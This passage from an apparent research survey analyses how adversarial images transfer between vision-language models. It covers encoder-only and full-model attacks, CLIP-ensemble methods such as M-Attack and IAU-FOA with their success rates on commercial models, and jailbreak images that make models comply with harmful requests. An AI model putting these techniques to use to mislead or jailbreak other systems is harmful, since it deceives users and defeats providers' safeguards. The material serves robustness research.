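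for any rotation $Q$. A full-model objective has the same value too, as long as the readout compensates for the rotation.

If images instead count as injected activations, the theory predicts that both kinds of attack will fail, because encoder-only images reach the victim's language model through the same unfamiliar projector. Yet encoder-only images often succeed, especially when the surrogate and victim share an encoder. The theorem does not explain why the two objectives select different perturbations, which is needed to account for the difference between the attacks. Dong and colleagues proposed that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do.

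### A toy example of surrogate-specific directions

A small invented example shows how such a difference could arise. An image has two pixels, and the attacker may change each by at most 1. The surrogate has the readout $(1, 3)$ and the victim $(1, -3)$, so they respond to the first pixel in the same way and to the second in opposite ways. A positive score means progress towards the attacker's goal.

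| Attack | Change to the pixels | Score on surrogate | Score on victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-model | (1, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Shared feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The full-model attack follows the surrogate's readout and changes both pixels by the full amount allowed. Most of its score on the surrogate comes from the second pixel, but changing that pixel weakens the attack on the victim. The other attack has a much smaller effect on the surrogate, but that effect transfers fully to the victim. Although both attacks change only pixels, the guarantee of exact transfer does not apply because the two models compute different functions of the input.

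The result depends on the victim's second weight being negative. If that weight were equally likely to be 3 or −3, the full-model attack would score 4 or −2. Its average would be 1, the same as the shared attack's, but its score would be less predictable. The result also depends on the attacker's goal. If any change in the output counted as success, the full-model attack's −2 would be a larger change than the shared attack's 1.

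The shared feature has a clearer advantage when the limit applies to both pixels together. If the change must have Euclidean length 1, the full-model attack becomes roughly $(0.32, 0.95)$, which scores 3.16 on the surrogate but averages 0.32 on a victim whose second weight is 3 or −3 with equal probability. The shared attack still scores 1. Real attacks usually limit each pixel separately, but every pixel affects many features, so changing pixels to move features that matter only to the surrogate can leave less room to move the shared ones.

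The example also assumes that the encoder's loss picks out the shared feature. This is a substantial assumption because a feature distance does not identify which features other models use. The surrogate's encoder must respond to the second pixel to some extent, since its language model receives pixel information only through the encoder. If the encoder responded equally to both pixels, a squared-distance loss would be 2 for the change $(1, 1)$ and 1 for $(1, 0)$, so an encoder-only attack with a separate limit on each pixel would change both.

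The assumption can hold if the encoder responds strongly to the shared feature and weakly to the other, and the surrogate's language model then amplifies the weak one. Under the limit on total length, the encoder-only attack would put its whole budget into the first pixel. A distance loss would still not distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(-1, 0)$, and $(-1, 0)$ scores −1 on both models. The attack could settle the direction by pulling the features towards those of a chosen target image.

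Research on image classifiers gives the idea some support. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that moves an image's features at a hidden layer closer to those of a target image. On measures of targeted transfer, it outperformed competition-winning methods by more than 30 percent. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* examines ResNet152 classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks changed the final classification, but the representations at early and intermediate layers still mostly matched the original class, as one would expect if such attacks relied on small changes that later layers amplify. In the same experiments, perturbations aimed at one intermediate layer had little effect on the classes represented at other layers, so disturbing an encoder's features at one depth may not carry through to the output.

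## Which component of the model governs transfer

An adversarial image affects a VLM through its encoder, projector and language model, so replacing one of them shows how much the attack depends on it. The available experiments suggest that the encoder governs the transfer of misperception attacks, even when the gradients pass through the full model, but they do not suggest that it alone governs the transfer of jailbreaks.

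### Four encoders in the same model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders and tested adversarial images made on each version against the other three. All four started from the same language model, Vicuna-7B. One version kept the original CLIP encoder. Another used FARE, a copy of CLIP that other researchers had hardened by training it on adversarial images while keeping its features close to CLIP's. The other two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet.

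The attack used the full model and maximized its loss on correct captions or answers. The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) at a perturbation budget of 8/255, where lower scores mean more damage.

| Images made on the version with | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
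| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely determines transfer. They describe transfer as strong within the CLIP pair and within the AdvXL pair but limited between the two pairs. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reached the same conclusion more than a year earlier in a nearly identical analysis.

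The data only partly support the division into families. Images made on FARE lower the CLIP version's score by 82 points, by far the largest transferred effect, but images made on CLIP lower the FARE version's score by only 4. Within the AdvXL pair, the loss is about 15 points in each direction. AdvXL-H images lower the score of FARE, which belongs to the other family, by more (21 points). The VQAv2 results fit the family pattern slightly better. Images made on either AdvXL model lower the other's accuracy by almost 6 points, and that of the two CLIP-based models by 2 to 5.

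Malik and colleagues found that attack images made on CLIP did almost nothing to three other models that also started from Vicuna, so a common starting language model is not enough for transfer. The experiment does not show whether attacks would transfer between models with identical language models. Each encoder got a new projector, and the language model was fine-tuned along with it, so the four language models no longer had the same weights.

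Their defence experiments also suggest that the encoder matters most, although these measure vulnerability to a direct attack, not transfer. Under the strongest attack, the average caption score on two datasets was 1.1 with the original CLIP encoder and 41.6 with a hardened encoder of the same size. Also training the projector and language model on adversarial images raised the hardened model's score only to 43.5. With the original CLIP, the same training left the score under attack at zero and cut the score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8. The projector and language model evidently could not learn to compensate for badly disturbed features.

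Adding a second encoder did not help either. Under a simpler attack, LLaVA's COCO caption score was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, but only 10.9 with AdvXL-G and CLIP side by side.

### Why transfer works better in one direction

Transfer between FARE and CLIP is asymmetric, so similarity between encoders, which is the same in both directions, cannot fully explain it. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also reports asymmetric transfer in tests on models that match images with texts.

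Mei and colleagues offer an explanation based on how hard each encoder is to disturb. They tracked the patch features over 100 steps of an encoder-only attack. Images optimized on FARE strongly changed CLIP's features, but images optimized on CLIP barely changed FARE's. A hardened encoder like FARE resists small, fine-grained noise, so an attack on it needs changes that disturb the features more broadly, and these also work on the ordinary encoder. An attack on ordinary CLIP can succeed with weaker changes that have little effect on FARE.

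The same study tested TeCoA, another hardened version of CLIP. Images made on TeCoA reduced the caption score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, while images made on FARE itself reduced it only to 48.6. Using the victim's exact encoder as the surrogate is therefore not always the most effective attack, at least with this loss.

### Comparing the two attacks on CLIP and FARE

Mei and colleagues used an encoder-only attack and Malik and colleagues used a full-model attack, but both groups tested CLIP and FARE inside LLaVA-1.5, with COCO captions and a budget of 8/255. Their results can therefore be compared, though neither group did so. The figures below are percentage reductions in the caption score relative to unaltered images.

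| Encoder attacked → encoder in the victim | Encoder-only attack | Full-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP → CLIP | 97% | 98% |
| FARE → FARE | 53% | 84% |
| FARE → CLIP | 66% | 65% |
| CLIP → FARE | 2% | 3% |

The full-model attack did much more damage than the encoder-only attack to the FARE model on which it was optimized, but the two transferred almost equally well to the CLIP model. When optimized on CLIP, both transferred poorly to FARE, again with little difference between them. For untargeted captioning, then, optimizing through the language model neither helped nor harmed transfer between these two encoders.

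The comparison is imperfect because the studies trained their models differently. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for larger images, and their attack used several correct captions and retried the images on which it first failed. Still, this comparison comes closer to holding the encoder fixed than the tests on Bard or the captioning comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

Feature measurements help explain the similarity. In the LLaVA version with ordinary CLIP, the projected features of the attacked images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 with those of the originals. The full-model attack had thus heavily disturbed the image content, much as an encoder-only attack is designed to do. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised the similarity to 0.71 and restored much of the captioning performance. Malik and colleagues infer that the damage occurs in the visual features,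 before the language model processes them.

### One encoder with different language models

Mei and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the encoder the same and changing the language model. They tested their encoder-only attack, VEAttack, on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, with a budget of 4/255. OpenFlamingo also uses CLIP ViT-L/14, but its language model is from another family and receives image features through extra attention layers.

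| Test (without attack → with attack) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | OpenFlamingo-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 115.5 → 7.1 | 119.2 → 6.5 | 79.7 → 3.7 |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 37.1% → 10.1% | 39.0% → 8.6% | 23.8% → 5.7% |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 74.5% → 38.4% | 75.6% → 37.6% | 48.5% → 32.8% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE), F1 | 84.5 → 42.8 | 84.1 → 44.7 | 65.7 → 59.6 |

The captions collapsed in all three models, so using a larger language model, a different language model or a different way of connecting it to the encoder did not prevent the damage. The attack also worked on ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to locate objects in a picture. With a budget of 2/255, it reduced ReCLIP's accuracy on one dataset from 48.2 to 27.1 percent.

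The later components still affect how much an attack damages the output. OpenFlamingo's score for detecting objects fell by only 6 points, compared with about 40 for the LLaVA models, although it was much worse at the task to begin with. In the captioning tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, VT-Attack fooled OpenFlamingo far more often than LLaVA-1.5, even though the two models have the same encoder.

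VEAttack targets the patch features because an attack on CLIP's class token, its one-vector summary of the image, reaches them only indirectly. The mathematical argument for this considers one attention layer, in which the class token draws on each of $n$ patches with a weight of about $1/(n+1)$. A gradient that starts at the class token reaches each patch with roughly that small weight. Combining the effects over all patches gives an upper bound on the change in the patch features, relative to the change in the class token, of approximately

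$$\frac{2\sigma + \sigma^2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the most that one of the layer's matrices can stretch a vector.

Mei and colleagues get a bound of $3/\sqrt{n}$ by treating $\sigma$ as close to 1, but they measured a value of 1.23. Using the measured value raises the bound to about $4/\sqrt{n}$, which for 256 patches is a quarter instead of a little under a fifth. The conclusion does not change, and an experiment supports it. Attacking the patch features alone left a caption score of 7.1, compared with 10.5 when the class token was attacked as well.

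### Bias without a language model

An attack that leaves out the language model may still find changes that don't work on other models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that match images with texts. Two were versions of CLIP, one built as a vision transformer and the other as a convolutional network. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, mix image and text features in shared layers.

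Yu and colleagues tested how much an attack depends on the surrogate rather than the picture. They optimized perturbations on images with almost no content, either random noise or the average of all the images in a dataset, and then added them to real photographs. These perturbations lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations optimized on the photographs themselves, but kept more of it on the other version of CLIP. They scaled the results so that success on the surrogate is always 100 percent, so the results show how well each perturbation transfers but not how strong it was on the surrogate.

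They call the part of an attack that depends on the surrogate its surrogate-specific bias, and they tried to remove it. Let $g$ be the ordinary gradient and $r$ the gradient associated with a perturbation made on a nearly empty image. The corrected direction is

$$d = g - \beta\,\frac{\max(g \cdot r,\, 0)}{\|r\|^2}\, r.$$

The fraction measures how far $g$ points along $r$, and $\beta$ sets how much of that component to subtract. The attack adds $d$ to its usual gradient at each step.

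With ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP's vision transformer as the victim, the correction at $\beta = 0.9$ raised the attack's success rate from 56.9 to 70.1 percent, where success means that the victim retrieves the wrong text for an image. Setting $\beta$ to 0.8 and 1.0 gave 66.5 and 63.9 percent, so the 70.1 percent may partly reflect a lucky choice of $\beta$. On TCL, which resembles ALBEF, the success rate fell slightly, from 93.3 to 91.9 percent. The study's main results give 97.7 percent for the same setting, and the study does not explain the difference. The attack also changes one word of the text, both with and without the correction.

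A small loss on a similar model and a larger gain on dissimilar ones are consistent with some directions working only within a family of models. Such directions may also help explain why images optimized on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 failed on other VLMs in tests by Mei and colleagues, even though the optimization did not use a language model.

### Why jailbreaks behave differently

A shared encoder let misperception attacks transfer from LLaVA to OpenFlamingo, but it did not let jailbreaks transfer between the Prismatic models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of attack require different things from the victim's language model.

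If the features from a shared encoder no longer contain the information needed to recognize the original picture, no language model can recover it, which is enough for an untargeted misperception attack. A targeted attack has to make the features resemble those of another picture. This could also transfer, because every VLM learns to describe ordinary pictures correctly.

Jailbreaks are different because the unusual features that make a language model comply with a harmful request can vary between models, and ordinary training does nothing to make them match. An image that makes one model begin its answer with "Sure" may therefore depend on the specific weights of that model or its projector.

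Several results fit this explanation. The misperception images that Malik and colleagues made on FARE worked on the CLIP version of LLaVA, even though its projector and language model were trained separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images became less effective when the same model was trained for longer. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, text jailbreaks seemed to transfer better between VLMs with related language models.

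### Results that do not fit

A jailbreak needs the encoder to produce the right features and the language model to react to them, so it is too simple to say that misperception depends on the encoder and jailbreaks on the language model. The jailbreak images that Wang and colleagues made on Qwen2-VL often survived fine-tuning of the language model, but failed completely once the encoder was fine-tuned too. Malik and colleagues found that hardened encoders made LLaVA produce much less toxic text under direct jailbreak attacks, without any training against jailbreaks. Sharing an encoder meets only the first requirement for a jailbreak to transfer.

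A more direct exception is the forced-text attack that Mittal and colleagues transferred from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, which has a similar encoder. But InstructBLIP was initialized from BLIP-2's weights, so the models share more than that. In contrast, an image that Bailey and colleagues optimized partly on InstructBLIP failed on BLIP-2. Transfer may depend on the forced text, and a short or plausible answer should transfer more easily than a complete sentence containing a web address.

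Misperception attacks can also be narrow. Mei and colleagues' full-model images optimized for questions damaged captions much less than those optimized for captions, even on the same model. Both attacks aimed for a wrong answer, so how widely an attack works depends not only on its goal but also on the loss and prompts used during optimization.

Targeted attacks can fail even when they use the victim's own encoder. In tests of such attacks by Zini and colleagues, raising the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.20 increased success from 9 to 25 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 41 to 46 percent on Granite-Vision, but success on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2 percent. Untargeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision nearly always succeeded, so its features were easy to disturb but apparently hard to steer toward a chosen target.

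Zini and colleagues do not report how close the features came to the target, so the optimization may have failed. They also note that some models expose intermediate features and others only final ones. If the attack on Phi matched features other than those its language model uses, even a close match could have had little effect. Either way, the success of untargeted attacks does not show that an attacker can make a model process an image as if it were a chosen picture.

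The constrained jailbreak images made by Cui and colleagues succeeded, so some ways of producing compliance must work on several language models, even if an unconstrained attack usually finds a way that does not.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the attacker's goal and the model's components separately. The Prismatic models are well suited to this because they come in many combinations of encoder and language model. On one of them, a researcher could run two full-model attacks with target sentences of equal length and similar initial likelihood, one describing an object absent from the picture and the other beginning to comply with a harmful request. A third attack would use only the encoder, pulling the image's features towards those of a picture of the object in the first target. All three would need the same starting images, budget and optimizer.

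The most informative test would use a victim with the surrogate's frozen encoder but a different language model. If the false description transferred from the full-model attack but the compliant reply did not, the attacker's goal would explain the difference. If neither transferred but the encoder-only attack still made the victim describe the object, the full-model loss would be the more likely cause. If the compliant reply transferred as well as the false description, the explanation based on the language model's weights would be wrong. Testing the images on a victim with the same language model but a different encoder would show how much transfer depends on the encoder.

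The measurements should include the likelihood of each sentence as well as the success rate, with unaltered images and images with random noise as baselines.

To separate the projector's effect on transfer from the language model's, a researcher could freeze both the encoder and the language model and train two projectors from different random starting values. Any loss of transfer between the resulting models would then have to come from the projector. Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison of one-stage and two-stage training could not establish this.

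## Tests of CLIP ensembles on commercial models

Companies rarely disclose which vision encoder a commercial VLM contains, so an attacker cannot simply choose the matching encoder as a surrogate. Attackers usually target several CLIP models at once instead, hoping that the hidden encoder responds as they do. In tests on GPT-4o, an attack on one CLIP model succeeded on 2 percent of images, while an attack on three succeeded on 95 percent. Neither attack involved a language model, so an image can also overfit to an encoder.

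### From one CLIP model to three

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues matched an image's features either to a target sentence or to a target picture that an image generator made from that sentence.

On the surrogates, matching the target sentence appeared to work better than matching a drawing of its content. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the altered images had an average similarity to the sentence of 0.570 when the attack matched the sentence and 0.302 when it matched the drawing. But the drawings themselves scored only 0.313, so the attack that matched the sentence probably exploited quirks of CLIP's scoring. According to *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, the 2023 study found that matching images transfers better, and later attacks adopted this approach.

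Zhao and colleagues tested their images on open VLMs. In 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* tested their method on commercial models, using one CLIP surrogate at a time, and the method succeeded on at most 2 percent of images. The same paper introduced M-Attack, which also moves an image's features towards those of a target picture. Unlike the earlier method, M-Attack averages over three CLIP models, and at every step it crops a random part of the altered image and enlarges it to full size before computing the features.

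In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to produce the perturbation directly. They trained it on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, using CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, then fine-tuned it with two more encoders. In one classification test, the extra encoders raised the success rate from 17.5 to 44.8 percent.

The 2025 comparison used 100 images and a budget of 16/255. An attack counted as a success if the victim's caption for the altered image was similar enough to its caption for the target picture.

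| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one CLIP model | 2% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Dong and colleagues' ensemble attack | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

M-Attack did about as well on models that reason before answering as on models that don't. It succeeded on 94 percent of images with OpenAI's o1. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it succeeded on 35 percent for the reasoning version and 37 percent for the ordinary version. The paper suggests that the reasoning takes place only in text and that reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts have similar vision components. If so, the reasoning starts from features that the attack has already altered.

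The high rates depend on a fairly large perturbation. At 8/255, the budget used in many tests on open models, M-Attack's success fell to 82 percent on GPT-4o, 46 percent on Gemini and 5 percent on Claude. At 4/255, the rates were 26, 11 and 1 percent.

### Overfitting to a single encoder

One version of M-Attack used no cropping and compared the whole altered image with the whole target image at every step. Of all the versions tested, it brought the images closest to their targets in the surrogates' feature space but was the least successful on the commercial models. A better score on the surrogates no longer indicates better transfer once an attack exploits details that only the surrogates respond to.

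Attack images can overfit to the surrogate even when the target is a closely related model. Zhang, Ye and colleagues made images on CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested them on CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller patches. With the image-matching attack of Zhao and colleagues, ViT-B/16 ranked the intended caption first for only 0.4 percent of images. SU, an attack that uses cropping, reached 6.8 percent with the same single surrogate. On GPT-4o mini, SU succeeded on 11 to 12 percent of images and the older attack on 2 percent, but both failed completely on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

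Yu and colleagues found similar overfitting in an untargeted attack on ALBEF. Their correction for surrogate-specific bias raised success from 52.7 to 67.7 percent on Claude 3.5 and from 58.7 to 67.5 percent on GPT-4o, without adding surrogates. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) also designed their attack in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* to avoid overfitting to a single fixed surrogate objective.

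A simple model shows why several encoders help. Suppose the gradient from encoder $i$ is

$$g_i = s + r_i,$$

where $s$ is the direction that all encoders share and $r_i$ is peculiar to encoder $i$. If the peculiar parts are independent, with mean zero and average squared length $\rho^2$, then averaging over $T$ encoders gives

$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{\rho^2}{T}.$$

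With $T$ encoders, the shared part keeps its full length, while the typical length of the encoder-specific part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, to about 58 percent of the original with three encoders and 29 percent with twelve. Most of what remains in the perturbation is then content that an encoder outside the ensemble is also likely to respond to.

Varied views work in a similar way. Cropping and enlarging an image changes which pixels fall into which patch, so a fine pattern that depends on one arrangement of patches loses its effect in the next view, while a recognizable shape stays recognizable.

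Experiments with M-Attack support this explanation. Rotating or shifting the image worked reasonably well in place of cropping, since both also change which part of the image is visible, but random color changes did not. The altered image had to be cropped for the attack to work well, but cropping the target picture made little difference. Very small crops, covering 10 to 40 percent of the image, reduced the success rate from 95 to 57 percent on GPT-4o and from 26 percent to zero on Claude, perhaps because they show too little of any object.

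Reducing the ensemble to one model cut M-Attack's success by about 40 percent. Removing just one of the three encoders had an effect that depended on the victim:

| Encoders used | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g-14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

ViT-g-14, the largest of the three, mattered most for GPT-4o and Gemini. ViT-B/32 made almost no difference on those two models, but without it the attack almost completely failed on Claude. An attacker who could not test the victim model would not know which surrogate matters, which is a practical reason to use a varied ensemble.

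### Adding more encoders

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how transfer changes with the number of surrogates. They first attacked random groups of up to 64 image classifiers, then groups of up to twelve CLIP encoders. In both cases success on other models roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

so that each doubling of $T$ added about the same number of percentage points. The constants $\alpha$ and $C$ varied with the victim and the target. The rule can only hold over a limited range, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

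In their mathematical argument, Liu, Chen and colleagues treat surrogates as random draws from the population of models that the attack must fool. As the number of draws $T$ grows, the optimized image approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and its average loss approaches the minimum at a rate of $1/T$. They found the logarithmic rule, which does not follow from these rates, by fitting their measurements. They acknowledge that their models are not independent draws.

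More surrogates can also make optimization harder. In the classifier experiments, the gradients of different models increasingly canceled out under a common optimizer, until almost no gradient remained to guide the attack. In the simple model above, this would happen if $s$ were very small. Optimizers that favor directions on which the models agree avoided the problem, and the logarithmic rule appeared clearly only with these optimizers.

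With all twelve CLIP encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack worked on every commercial model in the study, including Claude 3.5. The percentages below show how often the victim model's description mentioned the target.

| Victim | Cat | Bird | Ship | Deer | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 79% | 74% | 42% |

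Success depended more on the target category than on the victim model. On every model, attacks succeeded much less often for cars than for the other categories. Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 reduced success on GPT-4o to between 22 and 58 percent.

The perturbations also looked more like the target as the ensemble grew. This fits the idea that averaging keeps shared visual content, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. If the perturbation contains a faint picture of a cat, a victim model that mentions a cat is partly describing something in the image. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that at large budgets the attack becomes a way to generate pictures of the target.

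In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied the harder problem of making a single perturbation that disrupts any image on many encoders. Because using every surrogate at every step would be slow, their attack uses a few at a time, favoring those the perturbation has not yet fooled but also returning to rarely used ones. The pool contained up to 64 CLIP encoders, and the victims included nine other CLIP encoders.

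| Size of the pool | Average success on nine unseen CLIP encoders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The first four doublings added about 5.2 points each, the fifth added 4.4 and the sixth added 2.0. The logarithmic rule predicts equal gains from each doubling, so the last two were smaller than expected, though the larger pools also used more encoders at each step. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9 percent, so most of the benefit came from having a varied pool and not from the selection rule.

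The same perturbations affected open VLMs less evenly. Moving from one encoder to a pool of 64 increased the loss in caption score on the COCO dataset from 19 to 64 percent for BLIP-2, but only from 9 to 30 percent for LLaVA. The study's main tests did not include commercial models.

*VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, CVPR 2026) used eight encoders from the CLIP family, including two versions of SigLIP. The attack tries to isolate what the encoders share by finding the few directions along which the features of a set of reference images vary most. It then optimizes the altered image only along those directions.

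To check that these directions are shared, the researchers compared the ten leading directions of each pair of encoders on 1,000 images. The average overlap was 0.60 on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.12 for the ten directions with the least variation and about 0.01 for random ones. The printed formula only works for feature vectors of equal length, but these encoders' vectors differ in length. The plots suggest that the researchers instead compared how the images score along each direction, which would avoid that problem.

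Across seven open VLMs, VCP-Attack succeeded on an average of 87.6 percent of images with four encoders, 92.9 percent with six and 94.2 percent with eight. Across GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it averaged 75.3 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for M-Attack. M-Attack normally uses three encoders, so the difference could come from VCP-Attack's new objective, its larger ensemble or both.

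Adding more CLIP models to an ensemble does not average out the quirks that all CLIP models share. An attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* succeeded 82 percent of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52 percent on EVA-CLIP, 45 percent on SigLIP and 39 percent on InternViT. The paper calls this drop a preliminary sign that the attack partly exploits the geometry of CLIP's features. Some attacks from 2026 therefore add encoders trained differently, such as DINOv2.

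### How the studies judge success

Most of these studies use another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and the reported success rate can depend more on the criterion than on the attack. For M-Attack, the victim model described both the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The published success rate of 95 percent is the share of scores above 0.3. According to GPT-4o's instructions, a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but differ in content, and a score from 0.5 to 0.7 means that they share a subject.

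*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* also reports results for stricter thresholds on 1,000 images:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

About a quarter of the images counted as successes on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The threshold can also change which attack looks better. On Claude, AnyAttack had a slightly higher success rate than M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1 versus 19.4 percent) but a slightly lower one at 0.5.

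Even with the lenient threshold, the attack of Zhao and colleagues scored only 0 to 2 percent, so unrelated descriptions rarely reach 0.3. M-Attack clearly changes GPT-4o's descriptions, but it usually conveys only part of the target. Results were similar on a second measure, which compared the victim's description with keywords that the researchers had assigned to each target by hand. On GPT-4o, 82 percent of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54 percent matched at least half and 13 percent matched all.

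A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), reproduced the strict result almost exactly, with 22.4 percent for M-Attack on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.8. On the newer GPT-5.4, the figure was 2.1 percent.

The other studies used different criteria:

- Zhang, Ye and colleagues asked the victim itself whether the target text was highly, partially or not relevant to the image, and counted the first two answers. AnyAttack succeeded on 38 percent of images with GPT-4o mini and 31 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash.
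- Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether the description mentioned the target category. They also used a stricter measure that rejected badly distorted images, on which success exceeded 30 percent for most targets at a budget of 8/255.
- Zhao, Du and colleagues had a language model choose whether a caption was closer to the original image or to the target. They counted a success only if it chose the target in both possible orders.

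The 91 percent for cats on Claude 3.5 is consistent with M-Attack's 29 percent on the same model. Making the model mention a cat is easier than making its answer match the description of a particular photograph, and the attack on cats also used twelve encoders instead of three.

### Models released in 2026

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, uses three CLIP models, DINOv2 and the visual features of the small open VLM InternVL3-1B. It matches both the overall summary of the target picture and groups of similar patches, and it varies the brightness and color balance of the altered image during optimization. The budget was again 16/255, and success required a similarity score of at least 0.5.

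In August 2026 they tested it and two older attacks on five recent commercial models. The older attacks were M-Attack-v2, a successor to M-Attack, and MPCAttack, which combines features from different kinds of encoder. Each result covers 1,000 image pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
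| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Encoder-only attacks remained effective on commercial models in the second half of 2026, even under a stricter criterion than the one used to measure M-Attack's 95 percent success rate.

Older attacks have become less effective, but not on every company's models. Jia and colleagues reran M-Attack with their five surrogates on six slightly earlier models. It succeeded on 22 percent of images with GPT-5.4 and 29 percent with GPT-5.5, compared with 61 percent with GPT-4o at the same threshold in 2025. For Claude, the success rate rose from 5.5 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. The larger ensemble may explain part of that increase, though it did not prevent the decline on the GPT models. A change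 of encoder could cause either trend, but only the companies know whether they changed encoders. AnyAttack succeeded on less than 1 percent of images on each of the six models.

The color and brightness changes were among the most important parts of IAU-FOA. Average success on the six models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 percent without them, and to 69.2 percent without the patch matching. Random color changes had done little for M-Attack, so the benefit of a given variation seems to depend on the rest of the attack. Compressing the altered images as JPEG files reduced success only to 80.3 percent, while a filter that smooths out fine detail reduced it to 60.5 percent.

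These component tests used 100 pairs of images, which turned out to be easier than average. On the full 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0 percent on the same six models, compared with 85.5 percent on the 100 pairs. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also scored about 10 points lower on the full set. Small differences between studies that each test 100 images therefore mean little.

### The missing comparison with full-model attacks

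High success rates for CLIP ensembles do not show that encoders are better surrogates than complete VLMs. A fair comparison would give the full-model attack equally varied surrogates and the same crops, number of steps and image pairs. None of these studies did this, and neither did the direct comparisons by Dong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

How an encoder-only attack is carried out greatly affects its success. Using several encoders and random crops raised the success rate of encoder-only attacks on GPT-4o from 2 to 95 percent. With the same five surrogates, budget and number of steps, M-Attack averaged 34.8 percent on the six models tested by Jia and colleagues, while IAU-FOA averaged 75.0 percent. Both differences are much larger than the 12-point gap between encoder-only and full-model attacks on Bard. Varied views can also help full-model attacks, as Cui and colleagues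 found when they moved and rotated their jailbreak images during optimization.

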